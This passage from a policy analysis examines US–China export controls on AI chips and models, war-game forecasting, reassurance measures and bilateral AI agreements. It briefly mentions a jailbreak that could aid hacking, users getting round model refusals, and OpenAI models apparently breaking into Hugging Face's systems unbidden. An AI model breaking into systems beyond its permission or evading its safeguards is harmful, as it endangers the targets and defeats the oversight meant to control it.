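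China does not appear to have begun a crash programme, so the top two rows look more realistic than the bottom one for now. That could change even if the US never races. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let many groups build superintelligence with widely available hardware. American restraint would then only delay superintelligence, and the value of the delay would depend on how much safety research people completed in the meantime.

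## Why the effects of US actions are hard to predict

Predicting whether a US measure will backfire requires predicting how several groups will react to it and to each other. Chinese leaders decide in private and rarely explain themselves. American agencies and companies pull policy in different directions and often reverse it. Businesses and other governments look for ways around each new rule. The effects also appear years apart, so a measure that succeeds at first may fail later.

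### The chips Beijing discouraged its companies from buying

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Supporters hoped the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while opponents feared they would give Chinese AI developers much more computing power. Both sides expected large sales, and early demand suggested they were right. Reuters reported at the end of December that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock.

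Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Beijing then tried to push Chinese laboratories towards Chinese suppliers by discouraging them from buying the H200, although the chip beats the domestic ones they can get. Even this policy was hard to follow from outside. In mid-January Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were telling agents that the H200 was not permitted, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand.

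China's most obvious motive for discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips is to protect Huawei, but there are others. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that its H20 chip contained hidden security flaws. The next month, the Financial Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had insulted some senior Chinese leaders when he defended the H20 sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on US technology, and that Chinese officials then discouraged purchases of the chip. If the report is right, his remarks helped to prevent the sales.

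Beijing's response to the H20 suggested that it might turn down the H200 too. But outsiders still don't know which of Beijing's motives mattered most, how many H200s Chinese companies have legally received, or whether Beijing would relent if Huawei's supply fell far short of demand. If few chips arrived, allowing the sales did little of the good or harm that people in Washington expected.

### The order that shut out Americans too

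On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited a possible "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that could help people hack computer systems. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the US applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

The order was meant to keep a dangerous capability from foreigners while letting Americans continue to use it. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, although many of them will have become citizens.

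The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order did little for security in the meantime because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. But an earlier version of Mythos had succeeded more often, so the two companies' models were not equally dangerous. The article is more persuasive about the harm to defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software before the shutdown, and American security teams lost a tool for finding more.

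Graylin and Rosenwasser see moves by three foreign developers as responses to the order. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and advertised its "borderless" access. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own model as free of the risk of export controls. But developers cannot train such models that quickly, so the order can have affected only when they released the models and how they advertised them.

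Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They published the 61% figure less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the increase must have come before it.

It is unknown whether the order stopped any attack, how many customers left American suppliers for good, or whether Anthropic would have added the safeguards anyway. The order could help the US, despite being clumsy, if those safeguards later prevent a serious attack, but it could backfire if foreign governments gradually move to Chinese models because they no longer trust American ones.

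### A Commerce rule that other departments wrote

American policy has been nearly as hard to predict as Chinese policy. The Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule and suspended it six weeks later because of trade talks, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls* (2025). The department also took 18 months to repeal the AI Diffusion rule after dropping it. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

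The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of November 16, 2026 on overseas data centres came out of a scandal and a dispute inside the government. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

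The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury pressed for tighter controls while Commerce sought to protect the truce with China. An analyst might have expected the opposite, because Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the trade talks with China.

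The rule requires suppliers to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the data centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The compute of connected data centres is added together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

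The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries that the US considers likely smuggling routes, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The US may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, predicted in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect the American lead.

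China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the US insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This response was stronger than the one to an earlier tightening of chip rules in June, when Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) recorded only a protest. It was weaker than the response in August, when Global Times reported immediate restrictions on drone parts.

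Two days after China's threat, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly hour-long meeting in which Trump praised their "very special relationship". China then extended its pause on some mineral restrictions. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported on November 25 that Xi was keeping retaliation over chips on hold. On December 3, according to China's state broadcaster, a foreign ministry spokeswoman would say only that China's position on the controls was consistent. By then China had announced no countermeasure against the rule.

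Xi may have decided that good relations with Trump matter more than retaliation, or he may be waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule. China has had little to retaliate against yet, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get licences. The trade truce expires before that deadline. It is unclear how many licences the US will grant and whether Chinese developers will turn to Huawei, to smugglers or to data centres just below the limit. Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that enforcement could make a large difference to China's compute by 2030.

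The US export controls of October 2022 show the risk of judging a policy's effects too soon. Shortly after they began, CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* found "little to no response from Beijing" and said China had few options in the near term. Nine months after the controls, China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium.

### How predictions about the 2022 controls turned out

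The best-known forecasts disagreed about whether the October 2022 export controls would cripple China or backfire. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, written days later, described the controls as "strangling with an intent to kill". It accepted that a ban on chip sales alone could strengthen Chinese chip designers. But because the US was also restricting design software, chipmaking machines and the parts for those machines, the paper expected Chinese companies to have great difficulty using the extra revenue to catch up.

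A September 2022 article in ChinaFile, written while officials were still considering wider controls on tools, warned that these might be "self-defeating". It expected American toolmakers to lose sales and spend less on research. It also doubted that China needed further restraint, because the chipmaker SMIC's recent breakthrough in making 7-nanometre chips "may very well be its last". (Smaller numbers of nanometres indicate more advanced chips.)

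Other critics expected the controls to provoke China. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) predicted retaliation and faster progress towards self-sufficiency. The Cato Institute thought the controls would convince Chinese leaders that China needed to be self-reliant, and could even hasten an attempt to take Taiwan.

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
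|---|---|
| The gap in chip performance will grow (CSIS) | Mostly right: Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's |
| The tool controls will devastate China's makers of advanced chips (CSIS) | Mostly wrong: they kept producing, but at high cost and in small numbers |
| SMIC's 7-nanometre breakthrough may be its last (ChinaFile) | Wrong: SMIC has since made more advanced chips |
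| American toolmakers will lose sales and cut research (ChinaFile) | Wrong so far for Applied Materials, the article's main example |
| China will retaliate (ITIF) | Right |
| China will move faster towards self-sufficiency (ITIF and Cato Institute) | Probably right, but China remains far from it |
| China may move against Taiwan sooner (Cato Institute) | No invasion so far, though the prediction had no deadline |

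ChinaFile cited estimates that the proposed tool ban could affect 25 to 30% of Applied Materials' sales. But the company's revenue grew from about $25.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $28.4 billion in 2025, partly because Chinese buyers stockpiled older machines that the US still allowed. Its research spending grew from $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion over the same period. Applied Materials might have grown faster without the controls, but the controls did not force it to cut research.

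Neither camp expected China to be so far behind in chips but so close in AI models. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so forecasts that a chip shortage would cripple Chinese AI were wrong. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that denying China chips may have sped up its progress. But the small gap is also partly due to smuggled and rented American chips, which weakened the controls. The article in Foreign Policy In Focus, though critical of export controls on models, accepts that limits on the most advanced chip-printing machines have slowed China down.

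CSIS was most accurate about the controls' weak points. In 2022 it warned that Chinese cloud companies could buy extra chips for their data centres abroad and smuggle them into China, and that BIS had too little money and staff to enforce the rules. Large-scale smuggling followed. The forecasts were more accurate about the controls' direct effects on chip supplies than about how companies and governments would react.

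Several predictions used words such as "may" or "could" and gave no date, which makes them almost impossible to prove wrong. A useful forecast would give a probability and a date, such as a 30% chance that Huawei will sell more AI chips than Nvidia outside the US by 2030. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and found that most did no better than simple rules such as predicting no change. In his later forecasting tournaments, some people did much better, but mostly on questions whose answers were known within about a year.

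The controls could take far longer than that to show their full effects. After the US restricted exports of commercial communications satellites in the late 1990s, foreign manufacturers began to "design out" American parts so that they could sell their satellites without American permission, according to Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains*. The US relaxed most of the satellite controls in 2014, about 15 years after tightening them. If chips follow the same course, the most important results of the October 2022 controls may not be clear until the late 2030s.

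### What war games can add

In a war game, people play the leaders of opposing sides and respond to each other's moves in an invented crisis. War games help most with reactions that planners have not considered. Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran such games for the US government during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Someone playing the other side may think of some of those things.

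In September 1964 American officials played a war game called Sigma II, in which the US bombed North Vietnam but failed to make it give in. The US began a real bombing campaign six months later, and that failed too. The game had correctly shown that bombing might fail, although one success does not prove that such games are reliable.

War games are a poor way to estimate how likely something is. If teams playing China impose a blockade in three of 12 games, the true rate among similar players could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Playing more games would narrow that range, but only for those players and that scenario. American experts who play Chinese leaders bring their own beliefs about China, and they know that nobody will die if they make a mistake.

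Language models can play thousands of games cheaply, but they may not behave as people do. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested this in *Human vs. Machine*, a study first published in 2024. They had 214 national security experts play the American side in teams during a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. They then gave the same scenario to language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared the responses. In some simulations, a model chose the team's actions directly, while in others it first wrote a discussion between imaginary team members.

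The models and the experts broadly agreed on how to respond but differed in important details. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model used and whether it simulated a discussion first. Those discussions had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony", with little of the disagreement found in real teams. Telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices.

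Disagreement and personality make governments much harder to predict. The rule on overseas data centres followed a quarrel between two cabinet secretaries, and a simulation in which everyone gets along would probably have failed to predict it. The models in the study are now several generations old, and newer ones may imitate people better. But even a thousand simulated games would only measure how a model behaves, and nobody can check that behaviour against the private decisions of Xi and his advisers. War games, whether played by people or models, are better for finding ways a policy could backfire than for judging how likely that is.

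### What follows from uncertainty

Greater uncertainty makes both very bad and very good results more plausible. Suppose a control is equally likely to add six units of security or subtract two, for an average gain of two. Analysts then learn that they were overconfident, and that the control is equally likely to add ten units or subtract six. The average gain is still two, so the added uncertainty alone does not make the control a worse choice.

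Uncertainty does count against a policy if its worst results are much more harmful than its best results are helpful. If the bad outcome in the example also led to a war that did another eight units of harm, the control would do two units of net harm on average. This is a good reason to worry about measures that could provoke a Chinese attack. It is equally a reason to worry about restraint, which could be disastrous if it encouraged China to invade Taiwan.

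The effects of loosening a control can also be hard to predict. When Washington loosened its control on the H200 chip, forecasters were wrong about the result. Critics of the controls are therefore mistaken when they treat doing less as the safe choice just because nobody can foresee the effects of doing more. To show that restraint is safer, they need evidence about its likely effects, just as supporters of a new control do.

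Uncertainty may be a reason to prefer familiar policies to new ones, because governments and companies have already shown how they react to the familiar ones. It would have been a reason to hesitate before imposing the first export control on an AI model, and it is also a reason to hesitate before abolishing broad chip controls that have been in place for four years.

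## How to lower the risk, and weigh it against the risk of not acting

The US can make a measure less provocative by giving Chinese leaders good reason to believe that the US will not attack or dominate them. Political scientists call this reassurance. It is hard because an American government that did plan to dominate China would promise the same thing. Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a state can still make itself believed, but only by doing something that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by doing.

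Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 people and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union would have needed those tanks to invade Western Europe, so Western governments had reason to take him seriously. Gorbachev could take this risk because nuclear weapons would still protect his country if he had misjudged the West.

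Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that the US only wants to be secure. Suppose also that a US that only wanted security would take a certain step nine times out of ten, while a US seeking dominance would take it one time in ten. If Chinese leaders see the US take that step, they should raise their estimate to 90%. A speech about peaceful intentions should leave the estimate at 50%, because both kinds of government would give it.

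### Promises about power the US does not yet have

*Demonstrating Restraint* asks how the US could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is harder to believe than one about tanks, because AI might make the US so powerful that penalties that matter today would no longer hurt it. American aims could also change if a new president took office or the existing one was tempted by so much power.

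These problems rule out some signals that work elsewhere. Spending a fortune to show goodwill would prove little, because an aggressive US government would spend it too. Such a government has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a Chinese attack, since it could dominate China afterwards. Money already spent also wouldn't change what the US would want to do once it had the advantage.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If dominating China would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government, a penalty of 100 would make it keep its word. China would then not need to know whether the government was aggressive or peaceful, because both kinds would behave the same way. A penalty of 60 would not restrain the aggressive government, which is the one China most fears. The usual penalty, a damaged reputation, is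 probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country with a decisive advantage would need other countries' trust less.

The paper goes through a range of measures, from some the US could take now to some that need technology nobody has built.

| Measure | What the US would do | What China could verify | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
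| Diplomacy | Explain its aims regularly and promise to respect sovereignty | Whether the message stays the same over time | Talk is cheap, and today's aims may not last |
| Rules for AI models | Train models to refuse to help subjugate another country | The published rules, but hardly what secret models do | Users can get around refusals, and owners can retrain models |
| Limits built into chips | Block models with especially threatening abilities | Perhaps the chips themselves | The technology may be years away, and ordinary research can still yield weapons |
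| Appointments | Put people with a record of restraint in charge | Their public careers | People change their minds or leave |
| Oversight of secret weapons | Let more of Congress see AI weapons programmes | The rules, but not the programmes | New rules hint that such weapons are coming |
| War powers | Make the president consult Congress before striking first | The law | A strike by machines may fall outside it |
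| Escrow | Keep many AI chips in a country that could seize them | The number of chips there | The US might take them back by force |
| Active shields | Build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | Inspected weapons, but not the absence of others | Either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic penalties | Rig vital data centres to shut down if the US strikes first | The mechanism, if inspectors can see it | A false alarm could disable American defences |

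Changing the law on war powers is one of the more practical of these, but Congress would have to draft the change carefully. Presidents have claimed the right to use limited force without asking Congress first, provided they report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days, but an AI-enabled first strike could be over in an hour. A 2014 bill to strengthen consultation would not have covered such a strike, because it defined a significant conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. The gap is bigger for covert attacks, because a president can limit notice of them to eight congressional leaders indefinitely.

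The escrow proposal comes closest to providing the large penalty that the theory requires. The US could still use its chips abroad remotely as long as it kept its promise. But it would risk the compute lead that its export controls protect. China could also pressure the host country to seize the chips during an unrelated dispute.

Active shields would be easier to trust if their limits were simple. A missile that switches itself off inside Chinese airspace needs only its location, while one that has to detect whether someone has attacked the US can be fooled in many ways. China would still have to check that the US had no missiles without the airspace limit, and the US could not put that limit on its whole nuclear force without giving up its ability to retaliate against China.

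Rules for AI models are the hardest to verify. China would need to know that the American models it could inspect were safe, and that there were no powerful models it didn't know about. That could mean tracking most of the large data centres in the US. The rules would also have to carry over from each model to the successor it helped build, and nobody knows how to ensure that. Making the rules permanent would also endanger Americans, because developers may need to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong.

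US policy is currently moving the other way. The Pentagon has demanded models free of suppliers' usage limits, and the White House talks of "global dominance". A Chinese analyst would reasonably give these more weight than a promise about sovereignty.

### When China would not believe it

*Demonstrating Restraint* concedes that the measures available today would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the US would get a decisive advantage and would want to use it against them. Credible restraint might still be possible in that case, but it would take a large political effort and technical breakthroughs.

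According to the paper, reassurance is more likely to work on rivals who doubt that the US will get a decisive advantage. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the US would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the US would then use it to threaten China's survival. Multiplying the three gives a 12.5% danger. If reassurance halves the last chance, the danger falls to about 6%, and leaders who would attack only if it exceeded 10% would not attack. If they were already certain that the US would get a decisive advantage, the same reassurance would lower the danger from 50% to 25%, and they would still attack.

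The risk is also lower if Chinese leaders doubt that the American advantage would last. If they expect to catch up within five years, they need to trust American restraint only for those five years.

Reassurance can also backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons might persuade Beijing that the Pentagon expects to have such weapons soon. Once the US shows that it can bind itself, rivals may demand other limits. If China is set on expansion, as the deterrence model assumes, its leaders may take American restraint for weakness. The paper's answer is that restraint would protect the US from a preventive war, and that during the Cold War the US gave up some ability to win a nuclear war for the sake of stability.

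### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The two governments have made three announcements about AI that bear on the risk of war.

| Announcement | What the two sides undertook | What is known of its operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | To keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | It is a political statement without inspections |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for incidents | They have not publicly defined an incident |
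| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | By American accounts, to have some basic safeguards and to involve humans in major military actions | Trump said the leaders had not defined "minimum" |

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much, since the US had already adopted the same policy for itself and neither government was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war. The statement is still useful because either side would be embarrassed to break a public commitment, especially if a crisis tempted one of them to automate its retaliation. But it leaves out a great deal, including the risk that a president, while still in control of the decision, has only ten minutes to act on a false warning from an AI system.

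The September 2026 agreement came out of Xi's visit to Washington. Stan (2026) had summed up the leaders' earlier discussion in May with the title *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing*. On the day of the summit, Trump still expected no guardrails and said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

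Even so, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to AI that surpasses people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

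Before the summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

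The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen that month, which may have been the exchange the White House meant. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used the incident channel.

A working channel between the two governments could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If American models broke into a Chinese power company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, Washington would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The explanation would be more convincing if the US handed over technical records that would be hard to fake, so the two sides need to agree in advance on what they would share. China also has to answer when the US calls. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined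 a call from his American counterpart.

The "minimum guardrails" are the vaguest of the three. When Trump described them to NBC after the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, he said he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

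A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond nuclear weapons. Bessent's account is consistent with Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The word "involved" could arguably cover an officer who approves a thousand targets in an afternoon on a computer's recommendation.

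By Kydd's test, all three are weak signals, because a government with hostile aims could have agreed to them and given up almost nothing. Their main value is that officials who already meet regularly can negotiate stronger commitments and find out whether the other side believes the existing ones. Beijing also had a stronger signal to consider in November, the American rule on overseas data centres.

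### How the design of a measure affects the risk

A narrow control alarms Chinese leaders less than a broad one and gives them less reason to retaliate. The broad affiliates rule disrupted allies' business and gave Beijing an occasion to publish its October 2025 controls. But narrow controls are easier to get around, as Nvidia showed with the H800 and the H20.

Even a narrow control can build up China's industry, as the 2007 rule did. That risk depends more on whether Chinese suppliers can replace the product, as they can with Nvidia's chips but not yet with ASML's most advanced machines.

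For military AI, narrowness can reduce accidents. The Pentagon could exempt anything that feeds into nuclear warning or command from its 30-day target.

Reversible measures mainly help the US deal with retaliation. The US could suspend the affiliates rule within weeks and get China to suspend its October controls in return. But Beijing may make new threats if it expects Washington to bargain its controls away. Lifting a control also cannot undo what Chinese companies have learned or restore their trust in American suppliers. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, even though the US now allows sales.

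The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how to make a concession easier to reverse. If one of the participating governments reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. The US could loosen a chip control on similar terms, with the limits returning if inspectors found the chips in a military laboratory. But a promise meant to reassure China should be hard to reverse, because China has little reason to rely on one that the next president can easily cancel.

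Stating a measure's limits affects how much it provokes China and whether it gives China a reason to strike first. Jake Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" had no end point, so Chinese leaders could assume that the US would keep tightening its controls. He later described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but the US then widened the range of technologies several times. A more believable limit would include conditions for lifting a control, such as inspections of China's largest data centres, which Congress could write into law. But with clear limits, China would also know how far it can safely go.

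Acting with allies makes it harder for China to replace American goods. After the 2007 rule, sellers in other countries made up for some of the lost American exports. When allies join a control, American companies lose fewer sales to foreign competitors, and the chokepoint lasts longer. Allies can also pool stocks of rare earths in case China retaliates. But a joint control looks more like encirclement, so it provokes China more, and it exposes the allies to retaliation as well.

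### The case that doing nothing backfires

Some governments have regretted not using controls. In 1946 Britain let Rolls-Royce sell some of its best jet engines to the Soviet Union, hoping for trade and good relations. Soviet engineers copied one of them, the Nene, to power the MiG-15 fighter. By 1951 MiG-15s over Korea were shooting down so many American B-29s that the US Air Force switched the bombers to night missions. Soviet designers would have built a good jet engine eventually, but perhaps not in time for that war.

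A more recent example is American dependence on Chinese rare earths, which the US did too little to reduce after the warning of 2010. Building stockpiles and refineries would have left China with much less leverage in 2025. This kind of inaction is the easiest to criticise, because the alternative would have threatened nobody and so had little risk of backfiring.

The case for acting against China on AI is more contested. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. Dodge and Hochberg fear that China would cheat on any agreed limits. Both arguments assume that speed is the safe course for the US and leave out the danger of losing control of AI.

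Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes that danger seriously and still supports strict controls. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that democracies cannot safely slow their own AI development much if China keeps going. He therefore proposes slowing China for a few years by denying it chips and the machines to make them. The US and its allies could use that time to build AI more carefully, under common rules that keep their companies from racing each other.

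Suppose chip controls lengthened the American lead from seven months to 15. American developers could then spend eight extra months on safety and still be seven months ahead. Without the controls, spending those eight months on safety would put them a month behind. On this view, lifting the controls for the sake of peace would backfire by forcing American companies to hurry.

Amodei's argument depends on the controls slowing China more than they spur it on. Rhodium Group's scenarios support this for compute, at least until 2030. The argument also depends on the US government making US companies slow down, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest he would refuse. If nobody uses the extra time for safety, the controls give the US a longer lead in an equally dangerous race. Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though the common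 rules he wants would slow Anthropic as well.

The US could also slow China through an agreement that slows both countries, which China might accept if the two sides face a trust dilemma. Chip controls could make an agreement more likely by giving the US something to trade, or less likely by convincing China that the US wants dominance. An agreement would also need better inspections than exist today. Until those exist, Amodei's plan has the advantage of not requiring China's consent.

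### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how to compare the risks of acting and not acting. Suppose that, over ten years, a new control would cut the chance of China gaining a military edge over the US from 10% to 7%, but raise the chance of a war between them from 1% to 2%. Suppose also that war would be five times as bad as a Chinese edge.

| Expected harm | Without the control | With the control |
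|---|---|---|
| From a Chinese military edge | 10% × 1 = 0.10 | 7% × 1 = 0.07 |
| From war | 1% × 5 = 0.05 | 2% × 5 = 0.10 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The control backfires, because it raises the total from 0.15 to 0.17. It lowers the chance of a Chinese edge by three percentage points and raises the chance of war by one, so the two effects cancel out if war is three times as bad as a Chinese edge. If war is less than three times as bad, the control makes the US more secure.

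The same calculation applies to restraint. If the control already exists and repealing it would only reverse these effects, repeal leaves the US less secure whenever war is less than three times as bad.

The break-even point moves a lot with small changes in the risk of war. If the control raised that risk by half a point instead of one, war would have to be six times as bad for the control to backfire. If it raised the risk by two points, war would have to be only one and a half times as bad.

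Evidence can only partly help estimate the fall from 10% to 7%. Analysts can count chips, test models and estimate how much compute a control denies to China. But to estimate the chance of a military edge from this, they have to guess how much the Chinese army's strength depends on compute, and some useful military AI runs on ordinary chips.

The rise from 1% to 2% is much harder to estimate. The US and China have not fought a war since 1953. If the chance of war in any ten years were 1%, the chance of a peace that long would be about 93%. If it were 2%, the chance would be about 86%. Seven decades of peace are therefore almost no help in telling which figure is right, and they cannot be used to estimate how much a particular control would add to the risk. Experts can offer forecasts, but nobody has shown that they can detect a one-point change in the probability of such a rare event.

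The simple sum leaves out that a Chinese edge could also make war more likely, for instance by encouraging an attack on Taiwan. Suppose the edge would add ten percentage points to the chance of war. Cutting the chance of an edge by three points would then remove 0.3 points of war risk, so the control would have to add 1.3 points through provocation to produce a net rise of one point. If the edge would add 50 points, the control would remove 1.5 points, and the same 1.3 points of provocation would leave war slightly less likely than before. People who accept the deterrence model and people who accept the spiral model disagree largely about how much a Chinese edge would raise the risk of war and how much the control would raise it through provocation.

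How much worse a war would be than a Chinese edge depends partly on values. War games give some idea of the losses, and the nuclear attacks in some of them suggest that a war may be far more than five times as bad. The harm from a Chinese edge depends on what Beijing would do with it, which could range from winning disputes over fishing grounds to seizing Taiwan, and on how much Americans care about each outcome.

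Reassurance could improve this result. Suppose the US paired the control with commitments that China could check, and these halved the added risk, so that the chance of war rose only to 1.5%. The total harm would then be 0.07 plus 0.075, or 0.145, and the US would be slightly more secure with the control than without it. No study has measured whether the kind of reassurance now on offer could reduce the risk that much.
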